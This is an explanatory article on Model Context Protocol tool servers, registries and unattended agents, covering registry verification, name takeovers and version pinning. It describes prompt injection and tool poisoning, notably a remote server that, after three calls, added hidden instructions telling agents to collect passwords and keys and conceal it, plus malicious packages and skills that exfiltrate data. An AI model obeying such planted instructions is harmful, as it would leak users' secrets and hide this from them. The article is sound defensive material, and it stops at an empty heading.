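# Model Context Protocol tool registries and unattended agents: security and permissions

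## How agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard that lets AI applications work with outside software and data. A language model on its own only produces text, so an AI agent (a model that works through a task by taking one action after another) needs other programs to read files, query databases or send messages. In MCP these programs are tool servers, often called MCP servers, and the actions they offer are tools. The protocol sets the format in which an application requests a server's list of tools, calls a tool and receives the result. The AI company Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source had previously needed its own custom connector, and a shared protocol would let developers build against one standard instead.

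Anyone can publish a tool server, and public catalogues now list tens of thousands. Agents increasingly call these servers on a timer or in response to an event, with nobody watching. Somebody still has to decide which servers such an agent may use and what it may do with them, and that decision is difficult mostly because of how a single tool call works.

### Hosts, clients and tool servers

The protocol has three roles. The host is the application that runs the model and decides which tools the model can reach, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. The client is the part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with one tool server. The tool server is the program that provides the tools. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when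 it then connects to a server for local files.

Most of the responsibility for security falls on the host. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host control over connection permissions, user consent and the enforcement of security policy, and keeps servers simple so that they are easy to build. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. However, the model writes the arguments for each call to a server from whatever it has read so far, so information from one server can still reach another through those arguments.

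A host usually learns which servers to use from a configuration file. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of servers and the projects that use them, includes 9,200 entries collected from such files in public code repositories. One entry, from the repository of RedisInsight, a graphical tool for the Redis database, declares a server for GitHub. The entries show which servers were configured, but not whether an agent ever used them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, reports that many clients read configuration files inside a project as well as those in the user's own profile, so a project's developers can add to the list of servers. The paper also notes that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes modifying an agent's configuration.

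### One call, step by step

The example below adapts the weather tool from the *Tools* page of the current Model Context Protocol specification. It leaves out the identifiers and version fields that real messages include.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions, each with a name, a description and an input schema, which is a formal account of the arguments the tool accepts:

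```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns today's weather for one city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The host places these definitions in the model's context, the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The context also contains the user's request and the definitions from every other connected server. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk-assessment framework for open-source servers, describes the host adding the definitions during start-up, before the user has typed anything.

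Suppose the user wants to know whether to take an umbrella in Oslo. The model picks `get_weather` and supplies the argument, and the client sends the call:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "city": "Oslo" }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code and returns a tool result:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Oslo: 4 °C, light rain" }],
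  "isError": false
}
```

The host adds the result to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool. An agent on a long job may repeat this loop many times.

The model chooses a tool from its definition alone, without seeing the server's code, so the quality of a description can change what an agent does, as Tounoussi and colleagues observe. Nothing in the MCP exchange checks that the description matches the code. A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the specification warns against using a server's self-reported name to tell the two tools apart.

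The tool list can also change. In the specification's example, a client may cache the list for five minutes, and a server can notify subscribed clients of changes. The list may depend on the credentials sent with the request, so an administrator who inspects a server under a personal login may see different tools than the agent does.

The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can call them automatically. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the host show the user a call's inputs before sending it. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in standards documents, unlike MUST, lets implementers depart from the advice. A host that never shows an approval prompt can therefore still conform to the protocol.

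### Data and instructions in one context

After a few tool calls, an agent's context holds text from several sources. The user wrote the request, the host's developer wrote the standing instructions, and the servers' developers wrote the tool definitions. The tool results may contain emails, web pages or customer messages from strangers. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. When an attacker places that text in a tool definition, the attack is called tool poisoning.

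The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that current language models enforce no comparable boundary. A developer who combines trusted instructions and untrusted content in one prompt therefore cannot rely on the model to keep them apart.

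Developers mark the parts of a model's context by putting delimiters around documents, labeling text as coming from the user or from a tool, and warning the model not to obey anything inside the delimiters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The labels are part of the input, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned in training to respect them.

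*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves the stronger result that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. A transformer converts every piece of input into a list of numbers, and it uses the same numerical space for instructions and data. The paper compares this with ordinary computers, which keep code and data in the same memory and need outside enforcement to tell them apart. The theorem does not cover designs with an enforced separation, and it leaves open how rare training can make successful attacks.

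Such a design would first need a definition of what to separate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this among its open research problems and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. The definition is difficult partly because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds in data, as when they tell it to work through the to-do list in a shared document. A rule against ever obeying a document would break that task. With a finer rule, the system would have to recognise each new instruction and then decide whether it has the user's authority. Anyone setting up an agent therefore has to put any limit that must hold every time outside the model, in the host, the tool server, or the agent's credentials.

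### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine and typically serves one client. The host starts it as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the basic text channels between programs on one computer. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine, communicates over the web protocol HTTP, and typically serves many clients. In the documentation's examples, the server that reads files for Claude Desktop is local, while Sentry runs its server remotely on its own platform.

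A local server "runs with your user account permissions", according to MCP documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Without further restriction, a server installed to look up the weather can read every file that the user can read. Hosts commonly start local servers through launchers such as `npx` and `uvx`, which can fetch a published package and run it in one step, so adding a server to a configuration file may mean installing software.

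A remote server has no such access to the user's disk. It receives the calls and the access permitted by the token sent with them. But the user cannot inspect the code on the operator's machine, and the operator can replace it without sending the user anything. A local server can still send data off the machine. For example, a local server for GitHub runs on the laptop but passes its requests on to GitHub.

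### Registries and skills

A registry is a catalogue that people, clients or agents use to find tool servers. The MCP project launched a preview of its official registry in September 2025, and there are commercial directories such as Glama, Smithery and PulseMCP. Companies can also run a subregistry, a public or private catalogue that copies a central one and adds its own selection or checks.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that the number of active servers in the official registry rose from 3,510 to 18,966 between 30 April and 28 July 2026. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined a full download of the registry from August, which contained 72,606 records of individual server versions. None of those records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A registry entry gives a server's name, a short description and the package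 or address where a client can find it. The client must connect to the server to get the text that the model will read.

Estimates of the total number of servers differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. Tounoussi and colleagues searched five directories, six package registries and public code for projects that looked like servers, but they have not yet measured how many are false positives. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a census made to study advertising in tool results, searched more broadly, in part by trying likely server addresses on internet hostnames containing "mcp". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more selective count, the size of the company's own directory.

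| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July | servers in Claude's connector directory | over 950 |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | August | servers in the official registry | 21,643 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June | candidate server projects | 78,302 |
| *Ads for Agents* | November | remote servers and local packages | 504,756 |
| *Ads for Agents* | November | servers on which it found a tool | 98,542 |

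The gap between the last two rows probably has several causes. The census sent its probes without credentials, so it could get nothing from servers that require a login, and some addresses were presumably dead. The official registry's figure is the better guide to what someone choosing servers will find in a search. The larger figures indicate roughly how much exists outside any single catalogue.

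A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. In Anthropic's format, it is a folder with a main text file and optional extras. For example, an agent might use a tool to look up an invoice and follow a skill that explains the order in which to check invoices before paying them. Until recently, users installed skills separately. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta on 24 November that lets tool servers deliver skills alongside their tools. Claude loads a skill only when a task requires it, and the skill updates along with the server.

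That is convenient, but it also gives the model a second, much longer text from the server's operator, written solely to direct what the model does. As a safeguard, the extension includes a manifest with each skill, listing the size and a cryptographic checksum of every file (KIberblick, *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, 2026).

### History and adoption

David Soria Parra pitched the idea for MCP to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the two built the protocol at Anthropic over the following months. The first release supported local servers in Claude Desktop and included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. Remote servers and authorization followed in March 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation,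 the non-profit that also hosts Kubernetes and PyTorch. The project announced that by then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and other major products supported MCP, and about 10,000 servers were active (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

The specification dated 2026-07-28 made the largest technical change by removing sessions. In earlier versions, a client and a server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and list their features. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session ID for the client to repeat in every later message. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) traces this design to MCP's origins, when one desktop application communicated with one process on the same machine. This design worked badly for large remote services, which spread requests over many identical computers, because only the computer that had opened a session had a record of it.

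According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that must remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier in a tool result, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument on the next call. The identifier therefore travels through the model's context, where other text can influence how the model uses it. The specification recommends that a server with logins check the caller's permission on every call and never treat possession of the identifier as proof of permission.

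Old and new versions of the protocol will coexist for some time. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the rules allow a server to support both and set no date for retiring the old ones. The probes that *Ads for Agents* sent in November still opened with the handshake that the July version had dropped.

Use of the protocol has grown steeply in the past year. By Soria Parra and Delimarsky's count, monthly downloads of the official software development kits, the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers, rose from just over 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users or tool calls because automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, but growth this large is hard to explain without a large rise in real use.

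There is better data, up to February 2026, on what agents do with the tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 tools from public servers. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein also distinguished tools that read or analyse from "action" tools, which change something outside the model by, for example, editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage over 16 months, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These percentages are approximate because Stein could not observe actual calls and estimated usage from downloads of 3,854 servers. The rise matters more here than the exact figures, because a misled agent that can act is a bigger problem than one that can only read.

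### Unattended runs

An unattended run is agent work that a schedule, an event or another program starts, with no person present to approve steps. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, while its tools determine what it can do. The same agent with the same servers can require approval before every change during the day but not at night.

Schedules are the oldest way to start such a run and don't depend on MCP. A newer way is to use events. An extension that reached beta in November 2026 lets a server notify an agent when something happens, and OpenAI's *MCP Events* documents how developers can add these notifications to their own servers. In *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)*, Shapiro (2026) describes building an early version around an online shop. While the agent was restocking the shop, a person who had no part in approving its work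 opened a product page and began editing it. The agent was notified through the extension, waited until the person had finished, and then continued.

The specification advises that a human should be able to deny each tool call, which assumes that someone is present. In an unattended run, a person has to choose beforehand which servers and credentials the agent can use and which actions it may take, unless the host can stop and wait for someone to return.

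A hypothetical company runs an agent at 2 a.m. every night. The agent reads the support tickets that customers wrote during the day through a tool server for the help desk, looks up those customers' records through a second server, and posts a summary to the support team's chat channel through a third. Nobody looks at the run until the team arrives in the morning.

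## What a registry listing proves about a tool server

The company with the nightly support agent needs a tool server for its help desk. An administrator searches the official MCP Registry and finds an entry named `com.example/helpdesk`. Before accepting that entry, the registry checked that the publisher controlled the domain example.com, but it did not review the server's code.

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* lists Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among the official registry's backers. The registry holds only metadata, which includes each server's name, description and directions for finding it. The code stays in package registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Docker Hub for container images, or on the operator's own machines. The official registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so the company's internal server for customer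 records could not be listed.

The registry is still in preview. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced it without guaranteeing that the data would last, and in late November 2026 the documentation still warned of possible breaking changes and data resets. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, sets no target date for a stable release of the registry's API.

### What the publisher submits

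A publisher describes a server in a file called `server.json`. The example below adapts the one in Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart* to the help desk and leaves out the line that identifies the file format:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/helpdesk",
  "title": "Help Desk",
  "description": "Reads and searches support tickets.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
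      "identifier": "@example/helpdesk-mcp",
      "version": "1.4.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

A client can use this record to fetch version 1.4.0 of the package from npm and run it as a local server. For a remote server, the record contains a web address instead. A record can also list settings the server needs, such as an API key, and link to a source code repository.

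The publisher writes all of this. The format has no place for tool definitions, so the administrator cannot tell from the record which tools the server offers. A server with the description above might also have a tool that deletes tickets, and the registry could not detect the discrepancy.

### Proof of a name

Publishers must log in before submitting anything, and how they log in determines which names they can use. Someone who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice/`. A publisher must prove control of example.com to use a name that begins with `com.example/`.

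The Model Context Protocol project's authentication guide describes two ways to prove control of a domain. In both, the publisher generates a cryptographic key pair. The publisher then puts the public key either in a DNS text record for the domain or in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. At login, the publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry fetches the public key from the domain to check the signature. Only someone who can edit the domain's DNS settings or website could have put the matching key there.

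Only an Owner of a GitHub organization can now publish servers under its name. Previously, ordinary membership was enough, so any member could have published a server that appeared to come from the organization, or overwritten an existing one.

People other than the Owners may also be able to publish, because many projects publish each new version automatically and must give their build system a credential to do so. According to Model Context Protocol guidance on automated publishing, an organization's registry token can publish or overwrite any server under the organization's name, including servers from its other repositories. If the project stores its login credential as an ordinary repository secret, everyone who can write to that repository can run code that uses it. The guidance recommends restricting the credential to reviewed code and, as the strongest option, having a person approve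 each release.

The name check therefore shows that the publisher held the right credential on the day of publication. The administrator must still find out whether example.com belongs to the company that makes the help-desk software. A careful impostor could register a similar domain, prove control of it and receive a verified name. GitHub names reveal even less about the publisher, because `alice` identifies an account, not a known person or business.

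### Proof that the package belongs to the name

Without another check, the owner of a verified name could list somebody else's package as their own. The registry prevents this for most packages by requiring the package itself to contain the name of the registry entry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* gives a different rule for each kind of package:

| Kind of package | What must match or be present |
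|---|---|
| npm | a field in the package's metadata contains the entry's name |
| PyPI and NuGet | the package's README contains the entry's name, possibly in a hidden comment |
| Container image | a label on the image contains the entry's name |
| MCPB, a bundle in a single file | the download address contains "mcp" and points to a GitHub or GitLab release; the record includes a hash of the file |

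The first three rows link the npm package to example.com. Whoever controls the package has put `com.example/helpdesk` in it, and whoever controls the domain has listed the package.

MCPB bundles have no such link. The registry stores the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, but does not compare it with the file. Clients do that before installation. The comparison can reveal that someone has replaced the file since the publisher wrote the record, but not whether the original file was harmful, because a publisher can compute a valid hash for any file.

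Remote servers have no package to mark. The software company StackOne explains in its guide to getting a server listed that a requirement on the server's URL replaces the marker. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, of which 12,004 were available only remotely. An administrator therefore has an address but no package to inspect for about half the servers in the registry.

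None of the package rules covers the link to the source repository. The registry never reads a publisher's code, according to the authentication guide, so it cannot verify that the npm package was built from the repository in the record. An administrator who reviews the repository may therefore be reviewing different code from the code that will run. *Same Name, Different Server* found a GitHub repository listed in the registry records of 17,190 servers. For 2,548 of those servers, the repository no longer existed at the listed address, so an administrator would find no code there to review.

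The package rules also allow copying. Someone can take an open-source help-desk server, add a few lines that send tickets elsewhere, and publish the result as a new package under their own name. The copy would correctly pass every check, because the publisher does control both the name and the package.

### Versions, withdrawal and removal

Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes published version metadata as immutable, as on npm, so a publisher who wants to change a record has to submit a new one with a new version number. If the administrator approves version 1.4.0, its record should still name the same package and package version next month.

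How much a registry record fixes depends on what it points to. An npm record names an exact package version. A container record may use a tag such as `1.0.0`, which the image's owner can usually move to a different image, or a digest, which identifies one image by its content. For a remote server, the record fixes only the address, so the operator can change everything behind it without publishing a new version. The publisher can also issue a later version that points somewhere else entirely, which is a problem for anyone who has already approved the server.

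Publishers can now withdraw an entry, although the FAQ still says they cannot. A February 2026 change to the registry's source code, mirrored on GitCode (2026), lets a publisher mark one or all versions of a server as active, deprecated or deleted. The publisher can attach a short message, for example to recommend a replacement, and can reverse the decision later. StackOne's list of publishing tool commands includes one for changing this status.

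The registry hides "deleted" entries from ordinary listings. Anyone can still request them, and the registry automatically includes them when a catalogue requests entries changed since a given date. Otherwise, a catalogue that copied an entry earlier might never receive notice of its withdrawal.

A deprecated entry remains in normal use. In a discussion of a change proposed by stationeros (2026), Preeti Dewani, a member of the registry's working group, explained that a deprecated remote server may still be running for existing clients even if nobody maintains it, so its address stays reserved. A publisher who wants to use that address in a new entry must first mark the old one as deleted. An administrator should therefore treat "deprecated" as a warning about future maintenance and not expect the server to stop working.

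The registry's maintainers can also remove entries, but Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. The maintainers leave up servers that are buggy, duplicate other servers or have security vulnerabilities. They delegate code scanning to the package registries and to subregistries, and advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". An entry may have stayed online for a year only because nobody reported it.

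The 2025 preview announcement gave impersonation of legitimate services as an example of what users could report. The current policy does not name impersonation as a ground for removal, although some cases would presumably count as malware or illegal content.

### From the registry to a running server

The official registry was designed for host applications to use through subregistries, such as the one GitHub runs. The project expects subregistries to fetch new records only occasionally, for example once an hour. An administrator searching from inside a host is therefore likely to see a copy of the official record, possibly with a badge or ranking that did not come from the official registry.

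When the official registry's maintainers mark a server as deleted, subregistries that copied its record may remove it from their own catalogues, but the moderation policy does not require them to. If a subregistry rejects a server, the official entry does not change. It is useful for the administrator to find out who awarded a "verified" badge and for what, because the badge may mean that a security team tested the server, or only that the publisher once added a text record to a domain.

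A client installs `com.example/helpdesk` by following the directions in its record. It downloads the npm package, starts the program and requests the list of tools. By the time the administrator first sees that list, the program is already running on the company's machine.

Servers listed in the registry often fail to start. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active entries for local npm servers and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with a client. Another 150 failed to do so, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. With the same method, 16 of 24 hand-picked servers worked. Afsar did not retry, so some of the failures may have been temporary, and the result does not cover remote servers or other kinds of package. But the policy allows maintainers to remove servers that don't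 work, and a failure rate of more than a third suggests that they rarely do.

Mistakes in the records contribute to this. In a note from an earlier change, preserved on GitCode, a contributor to the registry's code reported that many published servers did not conform to the registry's format, and that many of those that did still had errors that made them impossible to configure. The contributor added a command that lets publishers check their file before submission, but using it was voluntary at the time.

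### Names that lead to the wrong server

Names in the official registry have a verified part and an unverified part. In `com.example/helpdesk`, the registry has checked `com.example`, while the publisher chose `helpdesk` freely. The publisher also chose the title "Help Desk", and the rules described above don't reserve it for one publisher. An application that displays only titles hides the verified part of the name.

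*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP does not require servers to have a cryptographic identity. A host trusts a server because of its address or its location on disk. If someone configures the wrong address, the host has no independent way to discover the mistake.

The largest study of such confusion predates the official registry. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in June and July 2025. Four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and PulseMCP) were indexes that linked to code elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, hosted or provided the code. Li and Gao visited the links in the indexes, checked whether the GitHub accounts behind them still existed, and compared npm package names.

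Abandoned accounts gave the clearest route to a takeover. The four indexes contained 1,379 dead links. For 212 of them, the GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. A new owner could then recreate the missing repository, and the old listing would lead to their code. Li and Gao found another 304 cases in which a developer had renamed an account and left the old name free. GitHub normally redirects the old address to the new one, but stops if somebody registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original. These were opportunities for takeover, not observed attacks. An index can remove these opportunities by checking its links regularly and deleting entries whose owner has gone.

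The official registry's login requirement helps only partly here. A stranger cannot publish under a name without controlling the account or domain. But the domain check tests control at login, so someone who buys an expired domain could pass it. A person who registers an abandoned GitHub username would presumably inherit its namespace too, unless the registry tracks the underlying account. *Same Name, Different Server* notes that the registry cannot distinguish a legitimate move from a takeover.

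Lookalike names were also common. Developers often add `-mcp` or `-mcp-server` to the name of the product a server connects to, and no rule governs who may use which form. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of this may be innocent, since several developers can independently build a server for the same popular product, but an administrator still cannot recognise the official package by its name. The safest source for the exact name is the product's documentation.

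Some publishers on mcp.so pasted their own GitHub access tokens into the public configuration examples. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token with write access could have changed the server under its real name and address. Li and Gao reported the problem to mcp.so and received no reply, but a later check found only one token, which had expired.

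### What the 833 vulnerable servers represent

Li and Gao also built MCPInspect, a program that examines servers before installation. It identified 833 servers with exploitable code flaws, such as tools that execute whatever text they receive. This figure is easy to misread as 833 out of 67,057.

The program scanned only those servers in the four indexes whose tools it could extract. It found 377 vulnerable servers on mcp.so, 157 on PulseMCP, 151 on MCP Store and 148 on MCP Market. The total is the sum of these counts, so a server listed in more than one index may be counted more than once. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and judged 37 to be vulnerable, a precision of about 90%. They did not measure how many vulnerable servers the program missed.

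The figure shows that a server could be listed despite a serious flaw in its code, though it is of little use for estimating how many servers are vulnerable today. The official registry still allows this, because its maintainers' policy is not to remove servers for security vulnerabilities.

### Two tools with one name

Even with the right servers installed, a host can call the wrong one, because tool names are unique only within a server. Suppose the help-desk server and the chat server each offer a tool called `send_message`. The help-desk tool sends a reply to a customer, and the chat tool posts to the support team's channel. If the host calls the help-desk tool by mistake, the nightly summary of everyone's complaints goes to a customer.

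Li and Gao tested four hosts for this problem and found it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name before showing the list to the model, so the model could tell the tools apart. But Cursor ignored the server's name when it made the call and always used whichever tool of that name came first in the configuration file. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue. The behaviour may have changed since, but a company can easily test its own host by connecting two harmless servers with identical tool names.

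All four hosts also tried to call tools that no longer existed. When a user removed a server and continued an old conversation, the model could find the tool in the earlier text and request it again. The hosts did not check the request against the current list of tools. The call failed, and the model sometimes chose an unsuitable tool instead.

The host can remedy these faults by recording which server each tool came from and checking that record at every call. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for shared agent infrastructure, would have catalogues do something similar by storing each tool with its server, its package version and a fingerprint of its content. Catalogues would also keep a server's description of itself separate from facts that the network had verified, so an administrator could see which parts of an entry were only the publisher's claims.

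### Names that clients resolve automatically

A configuration file often contains a name from which the client must determine what to run. Li and Gao give the example of the launcher `npx`. If the configuration asks for the `latest` version, `npx` fetches the package owner's most recent release every time it starts the server.

The nightly agent may therefore run different code each night, though nobody at the company has changed anything. The exact version in the registry record offers no protection if the configuration replaces it with `latest`. Someone who takes over the npm account can get their own code onto the company's machine at 2 a.m. without changing the registry record. Copying the exact version into the configuration prevents this particular substitution.

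### Discovery without a registry

A client that already knows a company's domain could look up the company's servers on that domain. The MCP project is developing Server Cards for this purpose. A Server Card is a machine-readable description that an operator publishes alongside a server, without needing a central catalogue.

A separate working group owns the card format and how clients find the cards, according to the Registry Charter. The card should become a subset of `server.json`, and the registry would show it with the details clients need to install local packages. In April 2026 the two groups were still aligning the formats and aimed to finish by the middle of the year.

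A card from example.com would prove roughly what the registry's domain check proves, that whoever runs the domain stands behind the description. It could also be more current than a copy in a subregistry. But no outside maintainer could remove malware, and there would be no public history of earlier versions unless somebody else kept one. An operator could also show different cards to different visitors. Server Cards could therefore make a known company's server easier to find, but they would not help the administrator decide whether to trust a company for the first time.

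### When an agent picks the server

When the administrator chooses a server, they can find its exact name on the help-desk company's website and ask a colleague whether anyone has used it. An agent that searches a registry during an unattended run usually has little more than the search results.

An agent that searches a registry at run time must choose a server mainly by its description, which is the least reliable part of a listing. Models already choose tools from unvalidated text of this kind, but in a run-time search the text also determines which server enters the model's context. A publisher can write a description to match the requests that agents are likely to make. The registry's working group has put ranking servers for users outside its scope, so the order of the results depends on the subregistry or host the agent uses.

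Broken servers make the problem worse. When a server fails to start, a person may give up or investigate, but an agent told to finish a job may keep trying other results until one works. It could end up sending customer data through an obscure server that it chose mainly because it ran.

Other text the agent reads can also affect the search. A support ticket might recommend a particular server, sincerely or as a prompt injection. If the host lets the agent install what it finds, a customer's message can influence which software runs on the company's machine.

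The nightly agent doesn't need this freedom. It does the same job with the same three servers every night, so the administrator can write the servers' exact names and versions into the configuration and turn off discovery. An agent with more varied work could search an allowlist instead of a public registry. The host should then match the server's full name, never just its title or description, and hold any request for an unlisted server until a person is available.

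### Questions for the listing and questions for elsewhere

For the administrator looking at `com.example/helpdesk`, the listing settles some questions and leaves others to different sources:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Did the publisher control this name at the time? | the registry's login check |
| Does the npm package belong to this entry? | the matching name inside the package |
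| Has the publisher withdrawn this version? | the entry's status, if the subregistry keeps it up to date |
| Does example.com belong to the help-desk company? | the company's own website or a contract with it |
| Which tools will the model see? | a test connection, using the same kind of credentials as the agent |
| What does the code do, and does it match the repository? | a review of the package itself |
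| What happens to the tickets on a remote server? | the operator's terms and whatever evidence it provides |
| Does the server need permission to delete tickets? | the company's own decision about the agent's job |

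## Checking a tool server before an agent uses it

The administrator has found the entry for `com.example/helpdesk` and confirmed that example.com belongs to the help-desk company. Before the nightly agent uses the server, someone has to check whether it is safe to run.

A server can be unsafe because its developer built it to steal, or because an honest developer made a mistake that someone else can exploit. Malicious developers hide what their code does, so the administrator has to examine closely who published it and how it behaves in use. Public vulnerability records or an automated scan can reveal many honest mistakes. In both cases the administrator needs to know who maintains the server, what it installs and runs, what it can access, whether it requires authentication, and what other software it depends on.

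### Who maintains the server

Postmark, a service that sends email for applications, has an official tool server whose code is on GitHub. In 2025 a developer outside the company copied that code and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi reported that the first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, contained one new line that added the developer's address as a hidden recipient of every email the server sent.

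An agent using the package could not have noticed the extra address, because the server added it after the model wrote the recipient and the text, and the tool result reported success. An approval prompt would not have helped, because it shows the model's inputs, which were correct.

npm recorded about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed that a fifth of these were in active use, which would mean about 300 organizations and between 3,000 and 15,000 copied emails a day. The real numbers could be very different. The developer deleted the package after the company got in touch, but deletion from npm does not touch copies that people have already installed. Users had to uninstall it themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

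A background check on the developer would have found a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. But the package would have failed a simpler test from its first version, because Postmark had not published it. For the help-desk server, the vendor's documentation shows whether the vendor published it.

A server that runs every night with access to customer data needs a maintainer who is honest and also responds to vulnerability reports. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends choosing supported projects and notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reported vulnerabilities to the developers of dozens of servers and found that most were individuals, many of them without a security contact. Some fixed the problem within a day, while others did not reply for weeks.

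### What the server installs and runs

The configuration entry for a local server is a command, which the host executes with the user's privileges. Model Context Protocol security guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. No one is there to read the command when an agent runs unattended, so the administrator has to read it while writing the configuration. npm packages can also run scripts during installation, so harm may occur before the agent makes its first call.

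Instructions can install software too. ClawHub is a marketplace for skills used by OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Koi (2026) examined 2,857 of its skills and found that 341 were malicious. By 16 February 2026, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the count of malicious ones had reached 824. Some of the later ones were disguised as security scanners.

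Of the first 341, 335 told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, according to The Hacker News (2026). A reviewer who looked only for harmful code inside the skill could have missed it, because users were told to download the program separately. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill runs with the agent's own authority. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting any software flaw.

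Tool servers can now deliver skills alongside their tools, so this check applies to the help-desk server too. The administrator should treat every prerequisite as part of the installation and find out who publishes it.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an attack attempted in August 2026 through a remote server called `productivity-suite`. The server had one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it, and both worked. After a client had made three tool calls, the server added instructions to its tool definitions telling the agent to look for passwords and keys on the user's machine and to conceal this. An administrator who tried each tool once would have seen nothing harmful, because two calls were too few to trigger the change.

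The attacker distributed the server by proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 proposals in 74 minutes on 10 August, and 17 of them added the server to a project's MCP configuration. No project had merged any of them through GitHub's normal process when Fogel reviewed them, so the attack may have had no victims. The server's public source code contained both the call counter and the withheld instructions, so in this case reading the code would have been a better check than trying the tools. Developers should review a proposed line in an MCP configuration as carefully as a new program.

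### Flaws that let outsiders run code

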